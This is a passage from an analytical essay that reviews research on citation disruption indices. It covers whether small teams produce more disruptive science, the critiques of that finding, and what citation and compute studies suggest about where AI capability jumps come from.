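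The researchers subtracted each author's average disruption score from the scores of that author's papers, and did the same with team sizes. They found that people write less disruptive papers when they work in larger teams than usual. Scores fell by 0.00018 for each additional author, compared with 0.00027 when the researchers ignored who had written what, so about two thirds of the effect remained. When they also controlled for subject matter, using a program that represents the wording of each title and abstract as 100 numbers, the fall was 0.00017, or 63% of the original. According to the abstract of the *Nature* article, too, most of the effect occurs as individuals move between smaller and larger teams.

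This makes it unlikely that the result only reflects which people choose to work alone, but it doesn't establish that adding colleagues makes a project less disruptive. The same person may explore a strange idea alone and later join a large team to develop it. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested in The Conversation that small and large teams may belong to different stages in the life of an idea. An unconventional idea starts with a few people and attracts money and staff if it survives early scrutiny. Team size would then indicate how far an idea had developed but wouldn't affect how disruptive the work was.

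Language models developed in roughly this way, with eight authors on the Transformer paper and 31 on the GPT-3 paper. If Galesic is right, splitting a large lab into groups of three wouldn't necessarily produce more new ideas. The preprint's results also show how much the type of project matters. Adding the subject-matter controls improved the statistical model's fit about tenfold, so a paper's topic predicted its disruption much better than its number of authors did.

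### Why small teams might be more disruptive

Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that small teams look for ideas in different places. Small teams cite older and less popular work, while large teams build on recent successes. In the preprint's data for articles published in 2010, the average age of the references was proportional to team size raised to the power −0.07. A ten-person team's references were therefore 10^(−0.07), or about 0.85, times as old as a solo author's, a small difference of 15%.

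The explanation also overlaps with what the index measures. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Lingfei Wu describes disruption as an eclipse, in which a new paper becomes more visible than the papers it draws on. Wu realised from this that if small teams are more disruptive, they should be citing less visible papers, which are easier to outshine. But a paper with obscure sources may score well because few people would have cited those sources anyway. It is hard to tell from the citation data whether a team revived a forgotten idea and made it famous or cited little-known papers in passing.

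Medium-sized teams did best at one kind of originality, bringing distant fields together. The preprint measured how unusual a paper's combination of sources was, based on how rarely articles cite the same pair of journals together. This kind of novelty increased up to a team size of about eight and then fell sharply. At twenty authors it was about a third of the level for solo authors.

Recognition also came later for small teams. Wu and colleagues measured this with a "sleeping beauty" index, which is high for papers that get few citations at first and a burst later, and negative for papers whose early fame fades. Papers by one or two authors averaged four times the score of papers by ten. Disruptive papers were also riskier. They were at first more likely than developing papers to be among the least cited 10%, and it took about twenty years for them to become more likely to be among the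 most cited 1%. According to the *Nature* abstract, small teams' work succeeds further into the future, "if at all".

The preprint describes a "ripple effect", in which large teams later take up the successes of small teams. The researchers selected 2,640 papers by three or fewer authors that had become famous after a long delay, and found that the share of their citations coming from larger teams rose steadily. This fits the idea that large teams finish what small teams start. But papers by more than three authors also grew from 9% of all articles in 1954 to 63% in 2014, so they would have made up a rising share of the citations to almost any old paper.

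Another possible explanation is that small teams have less to lose. A large team needs steady funding and success to keep going, and failure puts more careers at risk. Evans told Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at extending earlier work, which pushes them towards ideas that don't fit current trends. Evans also thinks that disagreements in large teams lead members to settle on what they have in common. The citation study didn't observe any of these motives directly, but the explanations resemble Arrow's argument that a newcomer has no old profits to protect.

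One result suggests that independence matters as well as size. Wu and colleagues compared about 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. The funders included the US National Science Foundation and its counterparts in China, Europe and Japan. Funded small teams tended to develop existing ideas, as large teams did. The preprint's supplement describes their work as less disruptive than that of larger teams funded by the same agencies.

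The preprint gives several possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, applicants may write cautious ones because they expect that preference, or a team may feel bound by the plan it submitted. If the last reason is important, a three-person group inside a frontier lab might behave like a large team whenever it has to justify its compute budget against a roadmap, while an equally small group that is free to change direction might not. This is only an analogy, because the study has no data on how companies manage their researchers.

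### Computer science as an exception

In the preprint, the consistent exceptions to the pattern are engineering and computer and information technology. The explanation given is that researchers in these fields often present their main results at conferences, while the study's database indexed only journal articles. This is especially clear in machine learning, where the Transformer and GPT-3 papers both appeared at a conference, although they were also published after the study's data end.

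A conference paper missing from the database doesn't receive a score, and its citations don't count towards other papers' scores. If 50 later conference papers cite a journal article together with its sources, and ten journal articles cite it alone, the database contains only the ten and the article appears perfectly disruptive. If the conference papers cite it alone and the journal articles also cite its sources, the article appears less disruptive than it is.

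The data also include very few large AI teams. Fewer than 1% of the articles that the database classes as artificial intelligence had more than six authors, and the preprint smoothed the results for these articles because they varied so much. The exception may therefore reflect the missing conference papers, the shortage of large teams or a real difference in how computer science works. Only a study that includes conference papers could distinguish between these explanations. The GitHub projects can't substitute for those papers, since they cover four years of programming of every kind and end before the Transformer was introduced.

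### Disruptive papers and capability jumps

Even a perfect citation record would not measure capability. Davis and colleagues made a sodium condensate more than a hundred times larger than the first condensate, which another group had made from rubidium a little earlier. Their work shared a Nobel Prize, but it scores −0.55 because people cite it with its predecessors. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, or 21%, had negative scores. They don't consider this a fault in the index, because they treat development as an equally important kind of advance.

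GPT-3, which scaled up a known design, was an advance of a similar kind. Each later paper that cites it alongside the Transformer or GPT-2 lowers its disruption score. A regulator looking for disruptive papers would have learned little about where the most capable system of 2020 would come from.

The index also gives landmark AI papers unremarkable scores. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) report scores of +0.10 for the paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that brought the attention mechanism to machine translation, and −0.06 for BERT, an influential Transformer model from Google. They calculated three versions of the index for language research between 2013 and 2022, and all three stayed near zero while Transformers replaced recurrent networks. They couldn't score the Transformer paper itself because its database records were fragmented.

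A paper can also get a high disruption score because others reuse its results. Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, returned to the question in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025). About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive came from papers that cited neither the work's sources nor any later work that built on it. Fang and Evans interpret these mostly as reuse of a ready-made part. Their example is the Transformer paper, which cites layer normalisation, a technique for keeping training stable, and uses it as a component without discussing the research behind it. Such a citation raises the disruption score of the layer normalisation paper without showing that it replaced anything.

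Awards for computer science papers that proved important years later provide a rough test of the index. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reports that the index ranked an award-winning paper above an ordinary one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and Xie dispute the small-team finding and prefer a different version of the index. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight versions, including theirs. None of them both identified honoured papers better than chance in every group and added useful information to a plain citation count.

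A capability jump may not even involve a publication. Until OpenAI released its pretraining losses, for example, outside researchers had nothing to cite.

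## Whether the small-team result is an artefact of measurement

A paper's disruption score depends partly on how many sources it lists. Take again the paper that 60 later papers cite alone and 20 cite with its sources, while 120 cite only the sources, for a score of 0.2. Suppose its authors had done exactly the same work but listed more sources. Some of the 60 would turn out to cite one of the added sources too, so perhaps 20 of them would move from "alone" to "with sources". Other papers cite the added sources and ignore the new paper, say 100 of them. The score falls to zero:

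(40 − 40) / (40 + 40 + 220) = 0

If large teams list more sources than small ones, they will tend to score lower even when their work is just as new and influential.

A developing paper's score can rise instead. With the 60 and the 20 swapped, the original score is −0.2. If a longer list moves 5 of the 20 papers and adds the same 100, the score becomes (15 − 65) / 300, or about −0.17. Long lists therefore tend to bring the scores of both kinds of paper closer to zero. This could easily hide disruptive work by large teams, but it does not explain strongly negative scores well.

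### Petersen's reanalysis and the citation window

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) reports that the average paper listed 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Teams grew over the same decades, so a study that pools many years of papers could find lower disruption scores for larger teams partly because reference lists were getting longer. Wu and colleagues controlled for the year of publication in their regressions, but not for the length of the reference list or the number of citations.

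Petersen and colleagues added both controls in an analysis of 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009 with up to ten authors, counting citations for five years after publication. An increase from 5 references to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06. An increase from one author to ten raised it by about 0.01, whereas the 2019 study's estimate implies a fall of about 0.002 for the same increase in authors.

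*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) also uses something close to a natural experiment. In 2011 the journal *PNAS* introduced a longer, online-only format, and its editors reviewed both kinds of article in the same way. The long articles had 57 references on average and the ordinary ones 41, but their team sizes and citation counts were nearly identical. The long articles scored closer to zero on the index, and the difference in references explained the whole average gap. The test measured only distance from zero, so it confirms that long reference lists push scores towards zero but doesn't show which papers benefit.

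The 2024 analysis then covered 7.8 million papers with up to 25 authors. Disruption again rose with team size, but papers with 25 authors scored only 0.09 standard deviations above papers with two. Petersen and colleagues described an effect of this size as noise.

Lingfei Wu, first author on the 2019 study, replied with two other researchers in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They argued that five years of citations is too few, because papers by small teams take longer to win recognition. They applied Petersen's first model to similar data and got the same positive result. When they used older papers with more years of citations, the effect changed sign at around ten years and was clearly negative at twenty and twenty-five.

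Papers from different years might differ for other reasons, so Lin and colleagues also took 676,831 papers from 2005 and gave each a five-year and a twenty-year score. The sign changed between the two scores here too. They controlled for references and citations throughout, so they address the reference-list problem as well as the time window. If they are right that ten years is the minimum, nobody can score the Transformer paper properly until 2027.

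### The same data analysed 320 ways

The two sides had used different databases and different statistical models, so Leibel and Bornmann ran both models on one set of papers. The index fell by 0.024 standard deviations per additional author in the 2019 model and rose by 0.006 in Petersen's. They then tried 320 combinations of the choices on which the studies differed, along with several versions of the index. Team size had a significant negative effect in 222 of them and a significant positive effect in 38.

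Changing the citation window made little difference in this exercise, and longer windows moved the estimates slightly in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues' explanation predicts. However, the sample was unusual because it contained only papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference records, and about four fifths of them were in biology or medicine.

Other choices mattered much more. Comparing papers by the same author made the effect more negative, while controlling for citation counts made it more positive. Changing the definition of the index also had a large effect. Leibel and Bornmann had explained in their earlier review that a later paper that cites just one famous source of an earlier work may have little to do with that work. Some versions of the index therefore count a later paper as "with sources" only if it cites at least five of the work's sources.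 Switching to such a version moved the estimate by more than Petersen's entire positive effect.

Leibel and Bornmann considered 60 of the 320 models defensible because they compare each author's papers with one another, control for citations and allow at least ten years for citations to accumulate. Of the 60, 58 gave a significant negative effect of team size and none gave a significant positive one. But the average effect was tiny. A team of seven would score about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, while the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30% of a standard deviation.

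One choice they left open was whether to control for the length of the reference list. Somebody with a radically new idea may have few predecessors to cite. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations, listed only six sources and started a line of research. If small teams write short lists for this reason, the short list is part of how they disrupt, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure. If they write short lists because of custom or the age of the paper, leaving out the control exaggerates their advantage. Both explanations are probably true of some papers, and they are hard to separate using citation records.

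### Equalising the reference lists

Huang and Xie tackled the problem more directly in October 2026. They analysed about 47 million papers published before 2020, each with at least five references and one citation. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until papers from every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as solo-authored papers, rather than adjusting the scores statistically. They then recalculated the index. Disruption fell with team size before the deletions but rose with it afterwards, at every citation window they tried, so the result doesn't depend on counting citations for only five years.

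Huang and Xie also shuffled the citation records, so that papers kept almost the same numbers of references and citations but cited different works at random. No paper can really have replaced another in the shuffled records, yet about 85% of the index's decline with list length remained. They note that real scores may still contain information, but their test shows that most of the decline can occur even if the papers don't differ in how disruptive they are.

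Their averages don't always show larger teams citing more. From the 1970s to the 1990s, solo authors had the longest average reference lists of any team size. In the 1980s they averaged 24.7 references, against 22.3 for teams of ten or more. If only the average mattered, the index would have penalised solo authors most. The explanation is probably that solo authors write more papers with very short lists, while a few very long lists pull up their average. The index is typically positive for papers with fewer than about 11 or 12 references and negative for those with more. Some of the small-team advantage may therefore come from short pieces, and Huang and Xie note that very short lists are especially common among editorials and comments.

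The deletions also bring back Hirsch's problem. If a large team really built on 40 earlier papers, deleting half of them makes its work look more independent than it was. Huang and Xie accept that deletion changes a paper's recorded predecessors, and they present the exercise as a check on the index rather than as proof that adding authors makes a project more disruptive.

### The one-reference index

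Huang and Xie's own measure avoids deletions. They pick one of a paper's sources at random and calculate the index as if it were the only source, then repeat this 30 times and take the average. This way, a longer list of sources doesn't add to the number of papers that cite "only the sources". Fang and Evans had used the same comparison in 2025 to score individual citations.

On this index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the increase appears in all four broad fields and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Its size is less certain, because a figure in the supplement shows an increase of 0.019 rather than 0.06. An increase of 0.06 is about 40% of the standard deviation across papers, while 0.019 is about 13%.

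To decide which index to trust, Huang and Xie tested both on six sets of papers that experts had honoured. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Honoured papers | Number scored | Original index | One-reference index | Length of reference list alone |
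|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Test of Time awards (computing) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The computing results look impressive, especially for the Test of Time awards, which go to papers that proved important years later. The Turing result deserves less weight because the test could include only 38 of 79 papers. For the *Science* breakthroughs, the original index did much worse than guessing, ranking the ordinary paper higher about three times in four.

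A high AUC also does not mean that a score can pick out rare breakthroughs. The comparison included about 41 million ordinary papers, so with an AUC of 0.94, roughly 2.4 million of them score higher than a Turing paper on average.

### What the new index rewards

Expert juries tend to honour famous papers, so an index could do well in this test by detecting fame. The formula suggests that the new one does. Suppose that 90 later papers cite a work but not the chosen source, 10 cite both and 100 cite only the source:

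(90 − 10) / (90 + 10 + 100) = 0.40

Now give the work ten times as many citations in the same proportions:

(900 − 100) / (900 + 100 + 100) ≈ 0.73

The score has nearly doubled, although later researchers are exactly as likely as before to cite the source alongside the work.

The original index has this property too, but there more citations make a disruptive paper look more disruptive and a developing paper look more developing. For example, a developing paper with 10, 90 and 100 scores −0.40, and with ten times the citations it scores −0.73. Negative scores are much rarer when the comparison involves one random source, because most papers that cite a work do not also cite that source. More citations then nearly always raise the score.

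Random choice also gives a minor source as much weight as the one a paper mainly builds on. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, found that a paper's most-cited source typically receives about 40% of all citations to that paper's sources. They argue that the original index mainly measures whether a paper displaces that one predecessor, as Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA displaced a rival model by Pauling and Corey. Averaging over all the sources can hide this displacement.

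Imagine a paper with ten sources and 100 citations. Of the 100 papers that cite it, 90 also cite its main predecessor, but only 10 cite any given one of the nine minor sources. Each source has another 100 citations from papers that ignore the new work. The score is −0.40 against the main predecessor and 0.40 against each minor source, so the average is:

(−0.40 + 9 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.32

If the papers that cite the minor sources are all among the 90, and no outside paper cites two of the sources, the original index is (10 − 90) / (10 + 90 + 1,000), or about −0.07. This paper would count as clearly disruptive under the new index, even though nine in ten of the papers that cite it also cite its main predecessor.

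Two weeks after Huang and Xie's paper appeared, Lin, Wu and a co-author replied with a similar objection. They used case studies of Nobel Prize papers, among other evidence, to argue that the one-reference index misclassifies developing work as disruptive. Prize juries also honour developing work, such as the 1995 paper on the sodium condensate, so an index that ranks nearly all honoured papers highly may not be measuring disruption.

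### Citations as an explanation for the large-team result

Larger teams are cited more. About 39% of the solo papers that Huang and Xie checked had never been cited, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors. A modest difference in citations could produce the entire rise from 0.19 to 0.25. Suppose that 90% of the papers citing a work do not cite the chosen source, and that 100 other papers cite the source but not the work. A work with 31 citations then scores 0.19, and one with 45 scores 0.25. This example shows that large teams could get the higher average without having displaced anything, though real papers vary far too much for it to serve as an estimate of the bias.

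Huang and Xie checked whether the length of the reference list alone could identify the honoured papers, and it couldn't (last column of the table). They didn't make the same check for citation counts in the main text or the supplement. This is a serious omission, because citations are the more plausible rival explanation.

Zhou and colleagues made the missing comparison in December 2026. In all five award sets they used, plain citation counts identified honoured papers better than the one-reference index did, and adding the index to the counts gave almost no improvement. The original index did add information to citation counts, but unlike the one-reference index, it couldn't reliably identify honoured papers by itself.

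Nobel papers were weak evidence for the original index too. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) shuffled citation records while preserving each paper's numbers of references and citations. The Nobel papers kept their high scores, so those scores came largely from the numbers of references and citations. Citation counts strongly predicted which papers had won a Nobel Prize, and a paper's rank on the disruption index made no significant difference after controlling for those counts.

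They also found that the original index can give a badly wrong score to a discovery that two papers share. If one of the two cites the other, every later paper that cites both appears to rely on an older source. In the extreme case, a single citation changes the score from 1 to −1.

Prizewinning papers may be a poor test because they have so many citations that other measures add little to a plain count. Zhou and colleagues want larger collections of papers that experts consider disruptive but that were never famous enough to win a Nobel Prize. Larrègue and Gingras go further and argue that researchers should first decide what they mean by innovation, because citation patterns cannot settle that.

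### How much of the small-team result survives

In their reply to Huang and Xie, Lin and colleagues claim that the original index shows no systematic dependence on the length of the reference list. That is hard to accept, given the formula, the *PNAS* comparison and the shuffled records. They also claim, more convincingly, that larger teams remain more likely to produce strongly developing work when their lists are equally long. Long lists mostly shrink scores towards zero, so they would not readily create this pattern. It may well reflect a real difference in how later researchers use the work of large teams.

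The one-reference index also varies with list length. Lin and colleagues found that it rises as lists get longer, and Huang and Xie acknowledge in their revised paper that it does so over much of the range. They describe the index as free of the automatic penalty for long lists, but not as independent of list length.

The small-team advantage reported in 2019 has shrunk but probably not reversed. When researchers compare papers by the same author and control for citations, the average advantage that remains is too small to guide a funding decision. The claim more relevant to sudden jumps was that solo authors were much more likely than teams of five to write a highly disruptive paper. Comparisons of average scores don't test this claim directly. It is probably among the most vulnerable to the reference-list flaw, because a paper with few references can reach a very high score much more easily.

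Huang and Xie's conclusion applies only to publications, so the 2019 results for patents and software remain untested. Their computing evidence is also of little use for judging AI research. The Test of Time papers come from 12 conference series that cover computer vision, data mining, databases, networking and several other areas. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the Transformer and GPT-3 papers, is not among them.

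## Citation studies of AI research

Most citation studies of AI compare universities with companies rather than teams of different sizes. The comparison is still relevant to sudden jumps because large companies have far more compute than universities.

### University novelty and company impact

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors all worked at universities, all worked at companies, or came from both. The collection includes papers from NeurIPS, a conference missing from Huang and Xie's set of Test of Time papers.

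Among papers published in 2015, those from companies were 74% more likely than those from universities to be in the most cited tenth by 2020. Company papers also had an average disruption score 42% higher. In a separate set of 173 notable vision and language models, universities were ahead around 2012, but in 2022 companies produced 25 leading models and universities produced two.

Liang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of sources was. Universities led on this measure, and in 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper.

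The papers that scored highest for novelty give little support to the idea that universities have the new ideas and companies turn them into powerful systems. They include a crop recommender based on an existing image-recognition network, a neural network for chest X-rays and a guide to software malpractice for technology companies. Several apply known methods to unusual subjects. A new general-purpose method assembled from familiar machine learning research, as the Transformer was, won't necessarily score highly.

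Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found in *Who is leading in AI?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta had also developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind language models.

The 42% lead in disruption is hard to interpret too. Disruption scores are usually close to zero, so a 42% lead can be a tiny absolute difference. If university papers averaged 0.010, company papers would average 0.014. The comparison also doesn't adjust for reference list length, and Huang and Xie still disagree with Lin and colleagues about how much that distorts the index.

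The ten most disruptive papers in the collection raise another doubt. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, is first, the Transformer paper is third, and PyTorch, a programming library, is fifth. Researchers cite Adam and PyTorch mainly because they used them, and Fang and Evans interpret that kind of citation as reuse of a ready-made part.

All ten papers are also very widely cited. A plain disruption index would probably put obscure papers at the top, since a handful of citations can be enough for a perfect score. The ranking may therefore give extra weight to citations. If the 42% figure uses the same scores, part of it could simply reflect the companies' lead in citations.

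Collaboration between companies and universities doesn't seem to combine the strengths of both. Liang and colleagues found that mixed teams mostly resembled company teams. Mixed teams' papers had more impact when the first and last authors came from companies, and were more novel when those authors came from universities. However, *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jee and Sohn that found greater novelty in collaborations, so the result may depend on the field or the measure.

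### Number of authors and number of chips

Liang and colleagues also estimated the effect of team size, measured by number of authors, while controlling for field, seniority and type of employer. Each additional author was associated with about 8% more citations in the first three years. Larger teams' papers were also more novel, with seven additional authors raising the novelty score by about as much as the gap between company and university teams.

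Wu and colleagues' main claim was about disruption, and the main text of Liang and colleagues' paper gives no team-size coefficient for disruption, so the novelty result does not test that claim, though at first it seems to contradict the small-team thesis. The result also agrees with the 2017 preprint, in which unusual combinations of sources became more common as team size increased to about eight. If the AI papers resembled more recent ones, few had enough authors to test what happens in larger teams.

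Eight of the ten papers on the list of disruptive papers have four authors or fewer. The exceptions are the Transformer paper, with eight authors, and PyTorch, with 21. It is unclear whether this is unusual without author counts for other papers of the same age.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-3. Most of the papers had been accepted at one of eight leading conferences, and the rest had been submitted to one but rejected or withdrawn. The accepted papers had a median of five authors and four GPUs, so the typical project was small in both team size and compute. The mean number of GPUs was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters.

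The GPU figures are rough. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs the authors had used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. They could compare the published number with the author's answer for 140 papers, and 46% of these had used more GPUs than reported. Some authors had not counted experiments that were left out of the final version. The true median could well be higher than four, though it would have to be many times higher for these projects to resemble a frontier lab's work.

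Citations rose modestly with the number of GPUs but more clearly with the chips' combined speed. Combined speed is closer to what Barnett calls hardware capacity, since four new chips can be faster than eight old ones. But well-known institutions tend to have both better chips and more readers, so the faster chips may not have caused the extra citations. Rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the amounts used in the two groups overlapped almost completely.

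Four GPUs were enough mainly because most of the papers used models that someone else had already trained. Only 13% focused on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. Nearly half studied how finished models behave or how to run them, and another 36% adapted existing models. The papers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. A university group that discovers a new ability in Llama counts as a small team by its number of authors and its own compute, but its discovery still depended on Meta's clusters.

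As long as large labs keep releasing such models, a small team can start close to the frontier, and counting only its own GPUs will greatly understate the compute behind its results. Many of these projects would become impossible if the releases stopped.

### Papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) classifies papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences up to 2022, but not NeurIPS, which was missing from the database used.

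| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index divided by papers | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% | 5.03 years |

Of the company-funded papers, 12% had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are misleading because the threshold for high impact was each group's own h5-index. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the past five years had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

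Dividing by the number of papers makes the comparison worse, because the index grows more slowly than the collection. If another 4,801 papers with the same citation counts were added to the company-funded group, its h5-index would rise but wouldn't double, so the index as a percentage of the paper count would fall even though the papers were just as good.

The medians avoid this problem, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for papers with other funding. But the type of funding explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Its correlation with citations was 0.133, which Gnewuch and Ruas interpret as 13.3% of the variance. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, just under 2%.

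Acknowledgements also don't reliably show who employs the authors. Researchers at a large lab may not thank their employer for funding, and their papers would then count as unfunded. The table is better evidence about the work that companies sponsor than about the work they do themselves.

Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across funding types would suggest. Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as insularity, but they also found that publicly funded and unfunded papers cited their own groups even more disproportionately. Liang and colleagues had reported the opposite contrast, finding that company authors formed an "industry bubble" while university authors cited both groups more evenly. The two studies define the groups differently, so both results could be right.

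Company-funded papers also cited more recent work, but their sources were only about three months newer on average. Wu and colleagues had suggested that small teams are more disruptive because they draw on older and less popular ideas. A three-month gap gives little reason to think that company funding makes researchers neglect older work.

### Whether breakthroughs use up ideas

James Evans also co-wrote *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examines the variety of ideas in the whole field. The study took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed at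 about 0.26 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

Researchers moved as well. Lu and colleagues labelled authors each year by whether they mostly published on AI, computer systems or theory, and found 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 53.8% were moves into AI. That sounds like a stampede, but researchers who switch back and forth between AI and another field would produce a figure of 50% by themselves. The excess of moves into AI over moves out of it was at least 70,000 over 36 years. (It could be much larger, depending on how many of the other moves were between systems and theory.)

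Lu and colleagues argue that this convergence makes the next breakthrough harder. A new approach usually combines existing ideas, including unfashionable ones. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they came to dominate AI. Ideas can also be lost if too few people work on them. Lu and colleagues compare AI with Tasmania, whose inhabitants lost bone tools, fishing and warm clothing over thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Some researchers attribute the loss to the small number of people left to learn and pass on each skill. AI researchers are numerous and well connected, but if they all adopt the winning method, too few could be left working on the others. A more successful breakthrough would therefore draw more people away from other methods and leave fewer ideas for the next one to build on.

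Lu and colleagues treated each noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as active from when the noun first appeared regularly until it had gone three years without regular use. The number of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, an image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but each surge faded. The total number of active ideas grew towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The total has begun to fall in the current period of large language models too, although Lu and colleagues consider this result provisional. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two major advances.

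New nouns are a crude measure of new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science long before 2017, so the field's most important recent idea might not register as new in these data. A fashionable new name for an old technique would also count as a new idea.

The Tasmanian comparison also has a weakness. Tasmanians had to learn their skills from living people, whereas a researcher today can read a 1990 paper that everyone else has forgotten. The delayed successes that Wu and colleagues identified show that this happens. Practical know-how is harder to recover from a paper, so the argument is probably stronger for methods that need specialised code or hardware.

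A field's share of attention can also shrink without the number of people in it falling. AI grew from 40% to over 55% of computer science papers between 2017 and 2025, so the share outside AI fell from 60% to about 45%. If the total number of papers grew by more than a third, the number outside AI still increased.

Progress at the frontier hasn't obviously slowed either. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in previous years, even as the vocabulary of published papers was narrowing. This doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, since a lab can improve its current approach for years without finding a successor, but it does mean that a fall in the number of published ideas is a poor guide to how fast capabilities will advance in the near term.

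On this argument, the next jump is more likely to come from researchers outside the dominant approach, whatever the size of their teams. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the next breakthrough, and that neither citation data nor peer reviews reliably identify the line of research that will start it. Reviewers' average stated confidence in their own judgement also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues conclude that institutions should protect a wide range of research because they can't know in advance which part will matter.

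### Work that companies don't publish

All these studies depend on researchers publishing what they find. Companies still publish a great deal. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted 44,832 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2025. Of the 28,370 whose authors' employers could be identified, 35% had at least one author from industry. But companies may not be publishing their most important results.

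Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, suggests that companies may have become reluctant to publish the work closest to commercial use.

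According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Slashdot's news summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), quotes a DeepMind researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. If so, a similarly influential paper written today might be missing from every dataset in these studies.

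Outside evaluators can't easily fill the gap. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

Ideas can still travel between labs when people change jobs, but citation databases don't record this transfer. Fortune cites data showing that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

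Secrecy can make citation counts overstate or understate what small teams contribute. Suppose a large lab discovers a method and keeps it secret, and two students independently discover it a year later and publish it. The students will receive the citations, even though the lab found the method first. Now suppose the students discover it first, and several labs build it into their next models without disclosing it. The students' paper may collect only a few citations, although it contributed to the most capable systems in the world.

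## How much compute new AI techniques need, and who gains from them

Citations show which papers researchers discuss, but not which ideas went into a powerful model. The developers of a few models have published that information. Two of these models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were among the best open models when they came out. Barnett read the technical reports on both, and on three earlier models in the same two series, and listed 36 pretraining techniques that the developers had used.

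### What 36 techniques took to develop

For each technique, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. Where a paper gave the number and type of chips, Barnett also calculated the hardware capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. One H100 chip has a capacity of about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Technique | Purpose | Year | FLOP | TFLOP/s | Developed at |
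|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | University |
| Transformer | Network design | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | Company |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 | Company |
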